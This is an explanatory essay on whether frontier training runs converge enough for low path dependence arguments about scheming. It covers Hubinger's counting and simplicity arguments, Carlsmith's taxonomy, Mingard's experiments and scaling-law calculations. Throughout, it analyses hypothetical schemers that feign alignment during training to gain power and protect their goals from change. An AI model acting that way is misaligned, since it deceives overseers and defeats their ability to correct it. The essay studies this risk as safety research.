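# Do frontier training runs converge far enough for low path dependence arguments about scheming?

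## What do arguments about scheming assume about the end of training?

In AI safety research, scheming means behaving well in training as a way to gain power later. Many authors call it deceptive alignment. Some arguments that advanced AI systems will scheme assume that training lasts long enough for the final model to depend only on the training objective and the built-in biases of the training process, not on the path training took. Researchers call this condition low path dependence. Whether training runs for the most capable ("frontier") models meet it is mostly a question about machine learning, and an answer would not by itself settle how likely scheming is.

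### What training settles and what it leaves open

The model behind a chatbot is a neural network, made of many layers of small processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, and that the model's internal features come out of this adjustment. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The algorithm is almost always some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It starts from random weights, runs the model on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. It then works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, moves every weight slightly in that direction, and repeats with the next batch.

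Developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with a smaller set of examples of the behaviour the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers or actions, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

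*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that pretraining typically accounts for most of the computation and data. Tendencies that a model acquires then may be hard to overwrite later. But recent gains in capability have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation when the model is used, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So "the end of training" can mean the end of pretraining or the end of a reinforcement-learning run that started from a pretrained model. Whether training runs converge far enough may depend on which is meant.

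Training data determines how a model behaves on the training examples, but not what it does elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave an example in the 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A network is trained to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, then shown the same shapes with the colours swapped. A network that learned to classify by colour and one that learned to classify by shape would have identical scores in training but give opposite answers on the swapped shapes. Hubinger says gradient descent always produces the colour rule. The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it choose one model over another that does equally well on the training data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) stresses that this bias is implicit in deep learning, meaning that nobody designed the algorithms to have it. Much of the literature interprets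 it as a preference for simple models.

The gap between behaviour in training and behaviour elsewhere is what would let a schemer through. Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, separates four kinds of deceptive AI, each narrower than the one before:

- models that pretend to be more aligned than they are;
- models that understand their training process and aim for high reward in it;
- schemers, which aim for high reward specifically to get power for themselves or other AIs later;
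- schemers whose plan is to stop training from changing their goals.

Some researchers define scheming more broadly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, counts any covert pursuit of misaligned goals as scheming. The arguments about convergence concern the narrower sense, in which a model behaves well during training as part of its plan.

Suppose a model has a long-term goal of its own and understands that bad behaviour in training would lead gradient descent to alter that goal. Its best policy, for now, is to do what the developers reward. A model that shares the developers' aims does the same thing, so the two have the same loss, and inductive bias determines which of them a run produces. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* makes the general point that identical behaviour in training can go with radically different outcomes in deployment.

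### Hubinger's two pictures

Hubinger said that researchers do not understand the inductive biases of training well, so he considered two scenarios. Under high path dependence, what a model learns early, or a small difference between runs, changes the final model. Predicting the outcome then requires working out what must be in place before something else can develop, how many steps that takes, and how much each step improves performance. Under low path dependence, similar training runs end in essentially the same model whatever happened early on, so one can predict the outcome by asking which model the inductive biases favour, without tracing the steps.

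There was some evidence for both high and low path dependence. In support of high path dependence, copies of the language model BERT sometimes generalised quite differently after the same fine-tuning. In support of low path dependence, Hubinger cited grokking, in which a small network settles on an exact rule long after training began, and experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues in which gradient descent arrived at particular models about as often as random draws of weights did. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both plausible. They were also the ends of a continuum, and a real training process might combine features of both, so that the final model can be predicted from early behaviour in the same run and also from other runs.

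The low and high path dependence stories both make two assumptions. One is that every run converges to the same behaviour on the training data, as Hubinger explains in a footnote to the transcript. Path dependence concerns whether runs that agree on the training data also contain the same algorithm and generalise in the same way.

The other assumption is that the shared behaviour requires a full understanding of what developers want. In an experiment with the video game CoinRun, an agent trained to reach a gold coin that always lay at the edge of the level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin exposes the mistake, and more training corrects it. Hubinger imagines developers repeating this process with increasingly varied and awkward situations until no model can do well without that full understanding. The talk's phrase for this is "the limit of adversarial training". It is a strong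 idealisation because it removes every model with only an approximate grasp of the objective before the comparison starts. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which restates many of the same arguments, drops this assumption on the grounds that developers will not have optimised the behaviour of dangerously capable AIs arbitrarily hard, so models that fall short of the maximum remain possible outcomes.

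Three classes of model remain possible under the idealisation. Hubinger explains them with an analogy from Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible.

- Internally aligned models are like Jesus Christ, who already wants exactly what God wants. The training objective is written into the model as its own goal.
- Corrigibly aligned models are like Martin Luther, who wants to find out what the Bible asks and then do it. The goal is a pointer to what the developers want, wherever the model's knowledge of that is stored.
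- Deceptively aligned models are like Blaise Pascal, who follows the Bible to stay out of hell and would rather be doing mathematics. The goal is something unrelated and long-term, and obedience serves it.

All three understand the objective perfectly and all three behave perfectly in training.

Under high path dependence, whether a model ends up internally aligned, corrigibly aligned or deceptive depends on the order in which it learns things. Early in training, it picks up proxies (rough stand-ins for the objective, such as "go right") along with knowledge of the world. To become internally aligned, it would have to perfect the proxies before learning about its training process. Hubinger thinks this is unlikely, because refining a proxy brings diminishing returns while the model still has a lot to gain from knowing the world better. Corrigible alignment needs a pointer to exactly the right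 thing, and every slightly wrong pointer lowers performance somewhere. Deception takes one short step, in which the existing proxies become long-term goals and the model, understanding its training, works out for itself that it should play along. From then on, the content of the goal doesn't affect behaviour in training, so the loss no longer acts on it. This argument requires the early proxies to last, which is the opposite of what the low path dependence argument requires.

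### The low path dependence case

Low path dependence arguments depend only on the properties of the finished model, not on the path training took to reach it. Hubinger picks two properties, simplicity and speed, that are almost certainly part of deep learning's inductive bias, and grants that there are others nobody knows how to analyse.

Simplicity here means how little code it would take to write down the algorithm that the weights carry out. As a first pass, Hubinger counts the possible models in each class. There is essentially one Christ, because there is one way to want exactly what God wants. There are several Luthers, because there is more than one way to point at the Bible. There are a great many Pascals, because a Pascal can have any long-term goal that obedience helps to achieve. Singling out a class that fills a share s of the space of possible models takes log₂(1/s) bits, or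 yes-or-no choices, so a larger class takes fewer bits.

The more careful version compares individual models, each divided into a model of the world, a planning procedure, and a goal. All three classes need the same knowledge and planning ability, so only their goals differ. The simplest internally aligned goal contains the whole training objective. The simplest corrigibly aligned goal is a pointer that leads to the objective in every training situation, which is shorter but still grows as the objective gets more complicated. A deceptively aligned model's simplest goal is whatever long-term goal has the shortest description, such as making paperclips, and its length doesn't depend on the objective. If the objective is complicated enough, the deceptive model is the simplest of the three.

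How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. In the standard mathematical form of a simplicity preference, each extra bit of description halves a model's probability, so a goal that is k bits shorter makes a model 2ᵏ times as likely. Being ten bits "underwater", as Hubinger puts it, means facing odds of about a thousand to one, which he thought developers could perhaps overcome with fairly ordinary methods. Ten thousand bits might require fundamentally different ways of training. Hubinger does not say in the talk which figure is closer to the truth.

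A bias towards speed, by contrast, favours internally aligned models over deceptively aligned ones. Each time it acts, a deceptively aligned model has to reason from its own goal to the conclusion that it should do what the developers want, which takes computation that an internally aligned model doesn't need. Hubinger accepted this but expected it to have little effect, because training that strongly favours fast algorithms seems to produce bad models. In a set of translation experiments with networks of different sizes, the smallest network that could fit the training data did worst on new data. Carlsmith guesses instead that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs whatever a schemer gains from having a simpler goal.

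In 2022, Hubinger concluded that deception was the more likely outcome for future systems under both pictures. In the later essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger describes most current large language models as pretty well aligned.

### Where convergence enters

The low path dependence case contains two arguments that later writers treat separately. The counting argument holds that more possible goals fit a schemer than a non-schemer, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Following Carlsmith's version, with one step added, it runs:

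1. A model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal: the one the developers specified, something that tracks it very closely, or reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, so long as good behaviour in training is an effective way to serve it.
3. So, of the possible models that do well in training, more are schemers than non-schemers.
4. Training picks among the models that do well roughly in proportion to their number, whatever route the run takes. *(This premise needs convergence.)*
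5. So, other things equal, training is more likely to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith states the argument without the premise about proportions and then asks what could justify the jump from "more schemers" to "probably a schemer". The most natural answer is that gradient descent in effect picks at random, with equal chances, from all the individual models that get high reward, though Carlsmith doubts this. Some objections to the assumption of equal chances have nothing to do with how long training lasts, and *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects the argument outright. But the assumption also requires that a model's chance of selection not depend on how easily a run can reach it from its starting point. If early training confines a run to one small region of the space of models, the number of schemers outside that region has no bearing on which model the run produces.

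The simplicity argument holds that a schemer's goal can be simpler to specify, so training that prefers simple models favours schemers:

1. Among models that do equally well in training, the training process favours simpler ones.
2. Schemers and non-schemers need the same knowledge and the same planning ability, so any difference in simplicity comes from their goals.
3. A non-schemer's goal has to contain the training objective or point to it, while a schemer's can be the simplest long-term goal there is.
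4. The run lasts until the preference for simplicity, and not the order in which the model learned things, decides which goal it has. *(This premise needs convergence.)*
5. So, for a complicated enough objective, training produces a schemer.

Arguments that rely on a preference for simplicity also assume that the run lasts long enough for that preference to determine the model's final goal. This premise is easy to overlook because the preference may act from the first step. Consider a model that already does as well as possible in training, with a somewhat complicated goal that it acquired early. The loss exerts no further pressure on that goal. Any remaining pressure comes from the inductive bias, which may be weak and has to move the model to a simpler goal without ever making performance much worse. That could take a long time or never happen. Carlsmith's *Arguments for/against scheming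 that focus on the path that SGD takes* says that if gradient descent can always find a way to the kind of model it favours, then "enough training" leads there and the path stops mattering. Some researchers expect such a way to exist because a network has so many weights that at least one route is nearly always open.

Long training lets the inductive bias determine which kind of model results, so convergence in this sense can make scheming either more or less likely. Carlsmith describes a run in which a model first develops long-term, power-seeking goals, and further training gradually turns it into one that merely seeks reward, because seeking reward directly takes less reasoning. The reverse is also possible. Training could gradually turn a harmless reward-seeker into a schemer if the inductive bias favors simpler goals.

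Evidence that runs do not converge would not guarantee safety. Carlsmith guesses that the path training takes matters, and that scheming is more likely if it does. He thinks a direct comparison of finished models favours non-schemers, so the most likely way to get a schemer is for a run to develop, early on, a goal suited to scheming and then stay stuck with it.

### Several questions under one name

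So far "path dependence" has sounded like a single quantity. Carlsmith objects to this usage, and separates three questions that it covers:

1. Would the same training process give an importantly different model if it started from different random weights?
2. Would a slightly different training process, for instance one with other settings, give an importantly different model?
3. Does the result depend on the fact that gradient descent has to build a model in steps, when it might have arrived at something else if it could jump straight to an end state?

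Whether training runs end in the same model is a separate question from whether building a model in steps restricts which models training can reach. Every run might end in the same model because it is the easiest to build piece by piece, while a better or simpler one stays out of reach. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which seems to have great difficulty producing wheels, plausibly because there is no good series of intermediate stages, and rerunning it would not obviously help. Conversely, runs with different starting weights can end in different models even though building in steps restricts nothing, if training amounts to a random draw from a fixed probability distribution over models. Mingard's experiments suggest it sometimes nearly does. Carlsmith accordingly notes that the varying BERT models, which Hubinger offered as evidence of high path dependence, are compatible with Mingard's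 results, which Hubinger offered as evidence of low path dependence.

The counting argument depends most on whether training builds models in steps. It can hold even if runs vary a good deal, provided that most of the possible outcomes are schemers, but it fails if training reaches only the models that are easy to build step by step.

Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger had already broken the idea up further in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process, and list eight properties that might go into it. (A "circuit" here is a part of the network that does one identifiable job.)

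| Property | The question it raises |
|---|---|
| Variance across runs | If only the random choices change, how much do the final models differ? |
| Sensitivity to the setup | If two laboratories follow broadly the same recipe with different details, how much do their models differ? |
| Distinct clusters | Do models that differ fall into a few separate types, or do they spread out smoothly? |
| Stability of clusters | Does a model that joins one type early stay there, even after a small push towards another? |
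| Mid-training prediction | Can an inspection halfway through show how the final model will turn out? |
| Sensitivity to early interventions | Does a small change to early training, such as a few special examples, alter the final model? |
| Survival of circuits | Do circuits that form early last to the end, or do later ones replace them? |
| Closed-form inductive bias | Can one tell which of two finished models is likelier just by inspecting them, without working through training stage by stage? |

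Hebbar and Hubinger warn that these properties may vary separately, and group them because they "hypothesize without proof that they are correlated". For example, a single scale of path dependence assumes that if the middle of a run predicts its end well, other runs predict it poorly, and they say they do not know whether that holds. In the discussion below the post, a commenter suggested asking about particular training processes instead of which "world" we live in, since some processes are probably far more path dependent than others, and the person who replied agreed. That is a reason not to infer the answer for frontier models from a few experiments on small networks.

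The counting and simplicity arguments depend most on the last property in the table. Counting finished models or measuring how simple their goals are makes sense if one can rank the models by inspection, but neither method captures what determines the outcome if one has to reason through training stage by stage.

Hebbar and Hubinger also drew simple diagrams of how a run might go. In one, features A and B develop early. A makes it easier for C to develop, and B does the same for D, but C and D exclude each other. The run can therefore end in either of two states, and an early intervention can decide between them. If C goes with corrigibility and D with deception, developers can reliably tell from a check shortly before the end which kind of model they are about to get. Hebbar and Hubinger label this high path dependence. However, they add that there may be a late reorganisation, similar to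 grokking, that would take the model from one of these states to the other if training did not stop first.

In a contrasting diagram, training continues long enough for the late change to happen. A component E develops and destroys both C and D, along with any safety property that came with C and had looked stable until then. Hebbar and Hubinger label this run low path dependence. Whether a real run fits that label may therefore depend partly on when its developers stop training.

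## What would it mean for a training run to have converged?

Machine learning practitioners usually say a run has converged when its loss curve flattens. Low path dependence requires more, because a run that got stuck in the first good model it reached also has a flat curve. "Converged" has at least five possible definitions, and a run can satisfy some without satisfying the others.

| Sense | Meaning | How to check it |
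|---|---|---|
| Loss plateau | Further training no longer lowers the loss noticeably | Average the loss over many steps and see whether the average still falls |
| Weights that stop moving | The weights settle at a point where the loss has no slope | Measure the slope over the whole training set and see whether it shrinks to zero |
| Forgetting | The final model no longer depends on how the run started | Change the starting point on purpose and compare the final models |
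| Agreement across runs | Runs that differ only in random choices give models that behave alike, also on inputs unlike the training data | Repeat the run with new seeds (the numbers that fix its random choices) and compare the models' answers |
| Equilibrium | Loss and inductive bias alone set the chance of each final model, as if someone had drawn it directly from a fixed distribution | Compare how often training produces each model with how often direct draws do |

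### Flat loss, moving weights

The gradient of the loss measures how steeply the loss changes with each weight. Optimisation theory usually tries to show that training ends at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, tested whether large networks reach such a point. They trained ResNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on the ImageNet photo collection for 90 epochs (full passes over the data). In the standard recipe, the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, starts at 0.1 and drops to a tenth of its value every 30 epochs. Within each 30-epoch stretch, the loss levelled off, but the gradient stayed about as large as before and the weights kept moving.

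In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, neither smaller steps nor a longer run reduced the gradient. They tried constant learning rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and the gradient was larger at the smaller rates. Extending the 0.01 run to 300 epochs lowered the loss a good deal but not the gradient. Transformer-XL, a language model they trained on Wikipedia text, showed the same pattern even more strongly.

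Their toy example shows how this can happen. On the surface 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 settles at a local minimum. With a step size of 0.04, it overshoots and hops between a few points indefinitely, but the loss averaged over many steps still looks flat. Zhang and colleagues proved something similar for neural networks: under certain conditions, the average change in loss per step shrinks towards zero even if the gradient doesn't.

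The proof doesn't establish how low the loss gets. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (2024) proves that SGD and its popular variant Adam can fail to reach the lowest possible loss in deep networks. A plateau also depends on the learning rate. Zhang and colleagues show that if the weights are still moving when the loss levels off, a small enough learning rate makes the next step lower the loss again.

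Some networks have no stationary points, which are settings of the weights where the slope of the training loss is zero and training could stop. Transformers, the networks behind language models, contain normalisation layers that rescale the signal passing through them, so doubling the weights just before such a layer can leave the output unchanged. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, which amounts to adding a penalty on large weights to the loss. Shrinking the weights before a normalisation layer then always lowers the total loss, so the slope is never zero. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) makes this argument, but adds that real normalisation layers include a small constant that does create stationary points, in dips so narrow that ordinary step sizes jump over them.

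Zhang and colleagues found one exception. On CIFAR-10, a much smaller image collection, the gradient did go to zero. The network could fit those images completely, which they think explains the difference between small and large tasks. Language models are like the large tasks in this respect, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty, so the loss can't fall to zero on text the model hasn't memorised.

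For scheming, though, it matters little whether the weights stop changing, because many settings of the weights compute the same function and a run can move among them without any change in behaviour. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022) argues that we shouldn't expect runs from different starting points to have the same long-run averages over weights. Some properties of the learned function can still settle in the same way wherever the run began. Even if the weights do stop changing in one run, they might have stopped somewhere else in another.

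### Forgetting and agreement

Fitting the training data does not remove the influence of the starting weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports that small image classifiers can get more than 99.5% of their training examples right and still score very differently on new images depending on how large their starting weights were.

The result of a run can also be independent of its starting point and still differ from the results of other runs. If you shake a die well, the result doesn't depend on which face was up at the start, but two throws usually give different numbers. Training would be like this if the order of the data late in the run determined which of two kinds of model it produced.

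Agreement between two models is easy to disprove but hard to establish. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers had fairly stable overall accuracy while their predictions for individual images varied a lot. In the comments on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Robert Kirk notes that one would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically every input, although their weights almost certainly differ.

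Even near-perfect agreement would leave some doubt about path dependence. In the same discussion, under *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, one commenter was ready to bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another disagreed and described a small demonstration in which a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, learns to separate two groups of points. Adding a penalty on the size of the weights changes the boundary the network learns. If the penalty applies only for the first 100 steps or so, its effect on the boundary is still there at least 5,000 steps later.

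The general objection is that even if all but one in a quadrillion random starts led to the same end state, a simple deliberate nudge could still send the run to a different one. Someone replied that this was a disagreement about words, because they would not call a process path dependent if the path makes no difference across the starts that training actually uses.

The reply seems fair for predicting an ordinary run, but it doesn't help the counting argument, which fails if runs agree only because ordinary starting points happen to lead to the same place. Developers also nudge their models all the time, for example by changing the data mixture or adding a stage of fine-tuning. The demonstration is informal and the problem tiny, so it shows that such nudges can last but not how often they do in large models.

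### Why the scheming arguments need equilibrium

In its simplest form, equilibrium means that the chance of ending with a particular setting of the weights, w, is

P(w) ∝ p₀(w) · e^(−βL(w))

Here p₀ is a fixed distribution over weights that takes no account of the data, L is the loss, and β is how heavily the loss counts. Now take two classes of model that have the same loss, as schemers and non-schemers do in Hubinger's idealisation. Write V for the share of p₀ that a class takes up, which one can think of as its volume. The loss terms cancel, leaving

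P(schemer) / P(non-schemer) = V(schemers) / V(non-schemers)

This is the counting argument's premise about proportions, corrected to count settings of the weights instead of goals. A class with few possible goals could therefore still be the most likely result if each goal corresponded to many settings. The simplicity argument can use the same equation, provided that simpler models correspond to more settings.

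Neither argument requires complete equilibrium. Both would still hold if training produced some kinds of schemer far too often and others far too rarely, as long as the total probability of a schemer was right. But equilibrium within each class is not enough. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant learning rate as moving toward an optimum and then bouncing around near it, with a stable long-run distribution. This is equilibrium within one valley, and it doesn't determine the odds between schemers in one valley and non-schemers in another.

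We can't tell from the loss curve which of these situations a run is in. The two classes have the same loss by assumption, so the curve looks the same whether the run has crossed between them many times or never.

Theory doesn't settle it either. Some training methods are designed to reach this kind of equilibrium. *MCMC* (2025) contrasts ordinary SGD, which looks for a single best setting of the weights, with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a variant that adds noise to each step to sample from a distribution. Ordinary SGD is also noisy, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that SGD would behave like the sampling method if this noise were equally strong in every direction and did not change as the weights moved. In real networks, the noise is stronger in some directions than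 in others. Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo (2025), in *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?*, study the equations for how SGD's distribution over weights changes with time. They write that almost nothing is known about these equations when the loss surface is more complex than a simple bowl, as it is for neural networks.

David Johnston raised a different problem in the comments under *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. A process might end at some preferred model among those with minimal loss, whatever route it took. That would look like low path dependence, but the process would never trade loss against inductive bias. At equilibrium, by contrast, a class of models can make up for slightly worse performance by being simpler or more numerous.

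The difference matters whenever the classes are not exactly tied on loss. Suppose schemers take up 1,000 times the volume of non-schemers, but their slightly higher loss cuts their chances by a factor of 20. At equilibrium, schemers are still favoured by 50 to 1. A process that minimises loss first, and uses inductive bias only to break ties, never produces a schemer. Johnston concluded that such a process has little inductive bias, so its models would not generalise at all. That seems too strong, because a consistent rule for breaking ties is itself an inductive bias, and a preference for the simplest of the tied models could generalise well. But the objection does show that claiming the route doesn't matter is different from claiming that training reaches equilibrium.

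### Gradient descent compared with random draws

The strongest evidence for equilibrium comes from Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They compared two probabilities for each function f that a network might learn from a training set S:

- P_SGD(f|S) is the chance that training from random starting weights ends at f.
- P_B(f|S) is the chance of getting f by drawing weights at random, with no training at all, and keeping only the draws that happen to fit S perfectly.

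If the two match, the volume that each function takes up among random weights predicts what training will produce.

To make the functions countable, Mingard and colleagues used tasks with yes-or-no answers and identified each function by its answers on a small test set. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST images and tested it on 100 others. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers for 100 images, so a typical function that fits the training data has a probability of around 10⁻³⁰.

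Mingard and colleagues estimated P_SGD by training the network a million times from new random weights, stopping each run at the first epoch with no training errors, and counting how often each set of test answers appeared. Other experiments used between 10,000 and a million runs. They couldn't estimate P_B by sampling random weights, because a network with random weights essentially never labels 10,000 images correctly, so they used an approximation. As a network's layers get wider, the distribution of its outputs under random weights approaches a multidimensional bell curve, called a Gaussian process, whose formula is known. One can then calculate how fitting the training labels changes this distribution, and sample functions from the result.

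SGD and random draws gave closely matching probabilities for the functions that came up often, typically within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found made up 97.7% of the probability for SGD and 99.96% for random draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random draws. Training therefore reached something like equilibrium, but individual runs still differed because there were tens of common functions.

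Mingard and colleagues got broadly similar results elsewhere:

| Network | Task | Training / test examples | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Odd or even digits (MNIST) | 10,000 / 100 | Usually within a factor of ten |
| Convolutional | Two groups of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 10,000 / 100 | Strong |
| LSTM, which reads text in sequence | Positive or negative film reviews (IMDb) | 45,000 / 50 | Reasonable |
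| Fully connected | Radar signals from the ionosphere | 301 / 50 | Fairly good |

Switching between Adam and three other variants of SGD changed the details but not the overall match. Training with Adagrad, one of those variants, for another 64 epochs after it reached zero errors also made little difference. Batch size had a visible effect. With Adam on the digit task, average test error rose from 1.13% with batches of 32 to 2.67% with batches of 512.

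The match between trained networks and random draws broke down when Mingard and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the training images. Average error was 13.4% for the trained networks but 5.8% for random draws. Training still found nearly all the functions that were common among random draws, but those functions made up only 24.3% of what training produced. Smaller training sets also weakened the match. The likely reason is that the match depends on huge differences in how much parameter space each function takes up. On clean data, some functions take up so much more than others that almost any search will find them first. Random labels shrink those differences, so other features of training have more influence.

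This limits how much the result can support an argument about scheming. A factor of ten is about 3.3 bits. An error of that size is trivial if schemers and non-schemers differ in volume by Hubinger's ten thousand bits, but it could reverse the answer if they differ by two or three. The match is also least reliable when the difference is small.

The experiments also don't show that where a run ends is independent of where it starts. P_SGD is an average over random starting weights, so each run's start could completely determine its end, and the averages would still match if the share of starts leading to each function equalled that function's share of random weights. Mingard and colleagues lean towards roughly this kind of explanation, because most of their runs stopped as soon as they fitted the data. They compare it to the evolution of RNA molecules, which first reaches the shapes that random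 sequences most often produce, without a long period of mixing. The counting argument only needs the right frequencies, however training arrives at them. But if those frequencies depend on which solution a run reaches first, there is no reason to expect longer training to produce a match where one is missing.

### From small classifiers to language models

Mingard and colleagues concluded that most of the bias towards simple functions is already present in the untrained network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) builds on findings that the bias comes from ReLUs, units in many networks that pass on positive signals and block negative ones. It reports tasks where the bias hurts performance and other units do better. The strength of the bias therefore depends on design choices, and a frontier model might not have the same bias as a small digit classifier.

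Das and colleagues found that whether the bias in the starting weights survives training depends on the whole training recipe, including the learning rate and weight decay. Recipes that generalise well tend to erase the influence of the scale of the starting weights. If frontier training does the same, its equilibrium distribution would have to differ from the distribution over starting weights that Mingard and colleagues used.

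Hebbar and Hubinger's post on path dependence discusses the possibility that SGD approximately samples in this way, but a footnote says that its writer mostly disbelieves the conclusions people draw from the work. The footnote gives no reasons, but there are some fairly clear ones for not applying the result to scheming in language models.

The most serious problem is how these experiments define a function. Two networks count as the same function if they give the same answers on 50 or 100 test examples from the same source as the training data. A schemer and a non-schemer would also give the same answers on such examples, so the method would count them as the same function. The low path dependence arguments depend on the ratio of schemers to non-schemers among networks that count as the same, which the experiments don't measure.

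Another difficulty is that the comparison only includes random draws that get all or very nearly all training examples right. A language model can't fit ordinary text that well, so its equilibrium would have to balance loss against volume, as in the formula with β. Mingard and colleagues barely tested that balance.

The training process is different too. One commenter on the path dependence post pointed out that large systems use AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and argued that the mathematics people apply to plain SGD is not relevant in practice. Mingard and colleagues did test Adam, which weakens this objection slightly, but they did not test it with weight decay on anything like a language model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning start from a pretrained model, so random starting weights are the wrong comparison for those stages.

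Reinforcement learning raises a further problem because the model's behaviour influences the data it trains on. If two runs begin to behave differently early in training, they will then learn from different data. Another commenter in that discussion expected this feedback to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. It also means there may be no single fixed loss with which to define an equilibrium.

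## Does pretraining reach the bottom of the loss?

Mingard and colleagues could stop a run when the network got every training example right. Pretraining a large language model has no such obvious stopping point. Developers mostly keep adding new text, so the model trains on most of its data about once, and they stop when they run out of text or computing budget. The loss is usually still falling then, though sometimes very slowly.

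### One pass over the data

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) points out that much research on training language models assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text. When every batch is new, the loss on a batch measures how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Memorising earlier batches doesn't help much, so the model has to learn patterns that carry over to the rest of the data, and its training loss is almost the same as its loss on held-out text from the same source.

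At the usual ratios of text to model size, a model can't memorise all of its training text, so no setting of the weights would bring the loss on the whole training set to zero. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind recommended training on about 20 tokens for each parameter (another word for a weight). According to a formula explained below, even a perfect predictor would still have a loss of about 2.6 bits per token on ordinary text. Storing the text exactly takes at least that much space, which at 20 tokens per parameter comes to about 52 bits per parameter, more than the 16 or 32 bits that computers normally use to store one.

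In the scheming arguments, inductive bias determines which model training produces from among those that perform equally well on the training data. A small classifier can reach the point where only inductive bias matters by getting every example right, but a language model never reaches it in a single pass over a huge body of text. Inductive bias still affects which patterns the language model learns first and how it represents them, but it does so while the loss is still changing the model.

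A rough calculation shows how close two models' losses would have to be for simplicity to decide between them. In the equilibrium formula, a model's probability is proportional to e^(−βL), and β would equal the number of training tokens if training followed Bayes' rule exactly. With 15 trillion tokens, a simplicity advantage of ten thousand bits would then offset a loss difference of only about 0.0000000005 nats per token. Real training probably weighs the loss much less heavily than this, and a schemer and a non-schemer might predict ordinary text equally well. But if one of them predicts it even slightly better, a process close to Bayes' rule would favor that model even if the other were simpler.

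### How much loss is left?

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a finished model with a simple formula, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the average loss per token on new text.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the floor, the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data.
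- A and a determine how much loss the model's limited size adds, and how quickly this shrinks as the model grows.
- B and b do the same for limited data.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the formula to the 245 data points from 2022 and gets E = 1.8172, A = 477.82, B = 2143.62, a = 0.3473 and b = 0.3672. The losses use natural logarithms, so E = 1.8172 means the ideal predictor typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 16%.

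Take Llama-3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. It trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The two removable parts of its loss are:

Limited size: 477.82 / (8 × 10⁹)^0.3473 ≈ 0.174

Limited data: 2143.62 / (15 × 10¹²)^0.3672 ≈ 0.031

The predicted loss is about 2.022, the sum of a constant 1.817, a parameter term of 0.174 and a data term of 0.031. Unlimited data would remove the data term. Doubling the data to 30 trillion tokens would multiply that term by 2^−0.3672, or about 0.78, which would lower the loss by 0.007. Doubling the number of parameters instead would lower it by 0.037, about five times as much.

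By this formula, going from 14 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss by only 0.0008. Kim and colleagues found that changing the random seed shifted the final loss of their much smaller models by about 0.008 (one standard deviation). The end of such a loss curve would look flat, but each doubling of the data still removes the same fraction of what remains of the data term, so whether a run has plateaued depends on how much further one imagines training it. The formula describes the final losses of runs of different lengths. It doesn't describe how the loss changes within one run, where lowering the learning rate lowers the loss further.

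A compute-optimal run stops much further from a plateau. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so with a fixed budget, 1% more data means a model about 1% smaller. The best split is the one where a small percentage increase in either would lower the loss equally, so developers who follow the compute-optimal recipe deliberately stop training while more data would still help about as much as a bigger model. Under the formula, limited data at that split accounts for a/(a + b) of the removable loss, which is 49% with the constants above.

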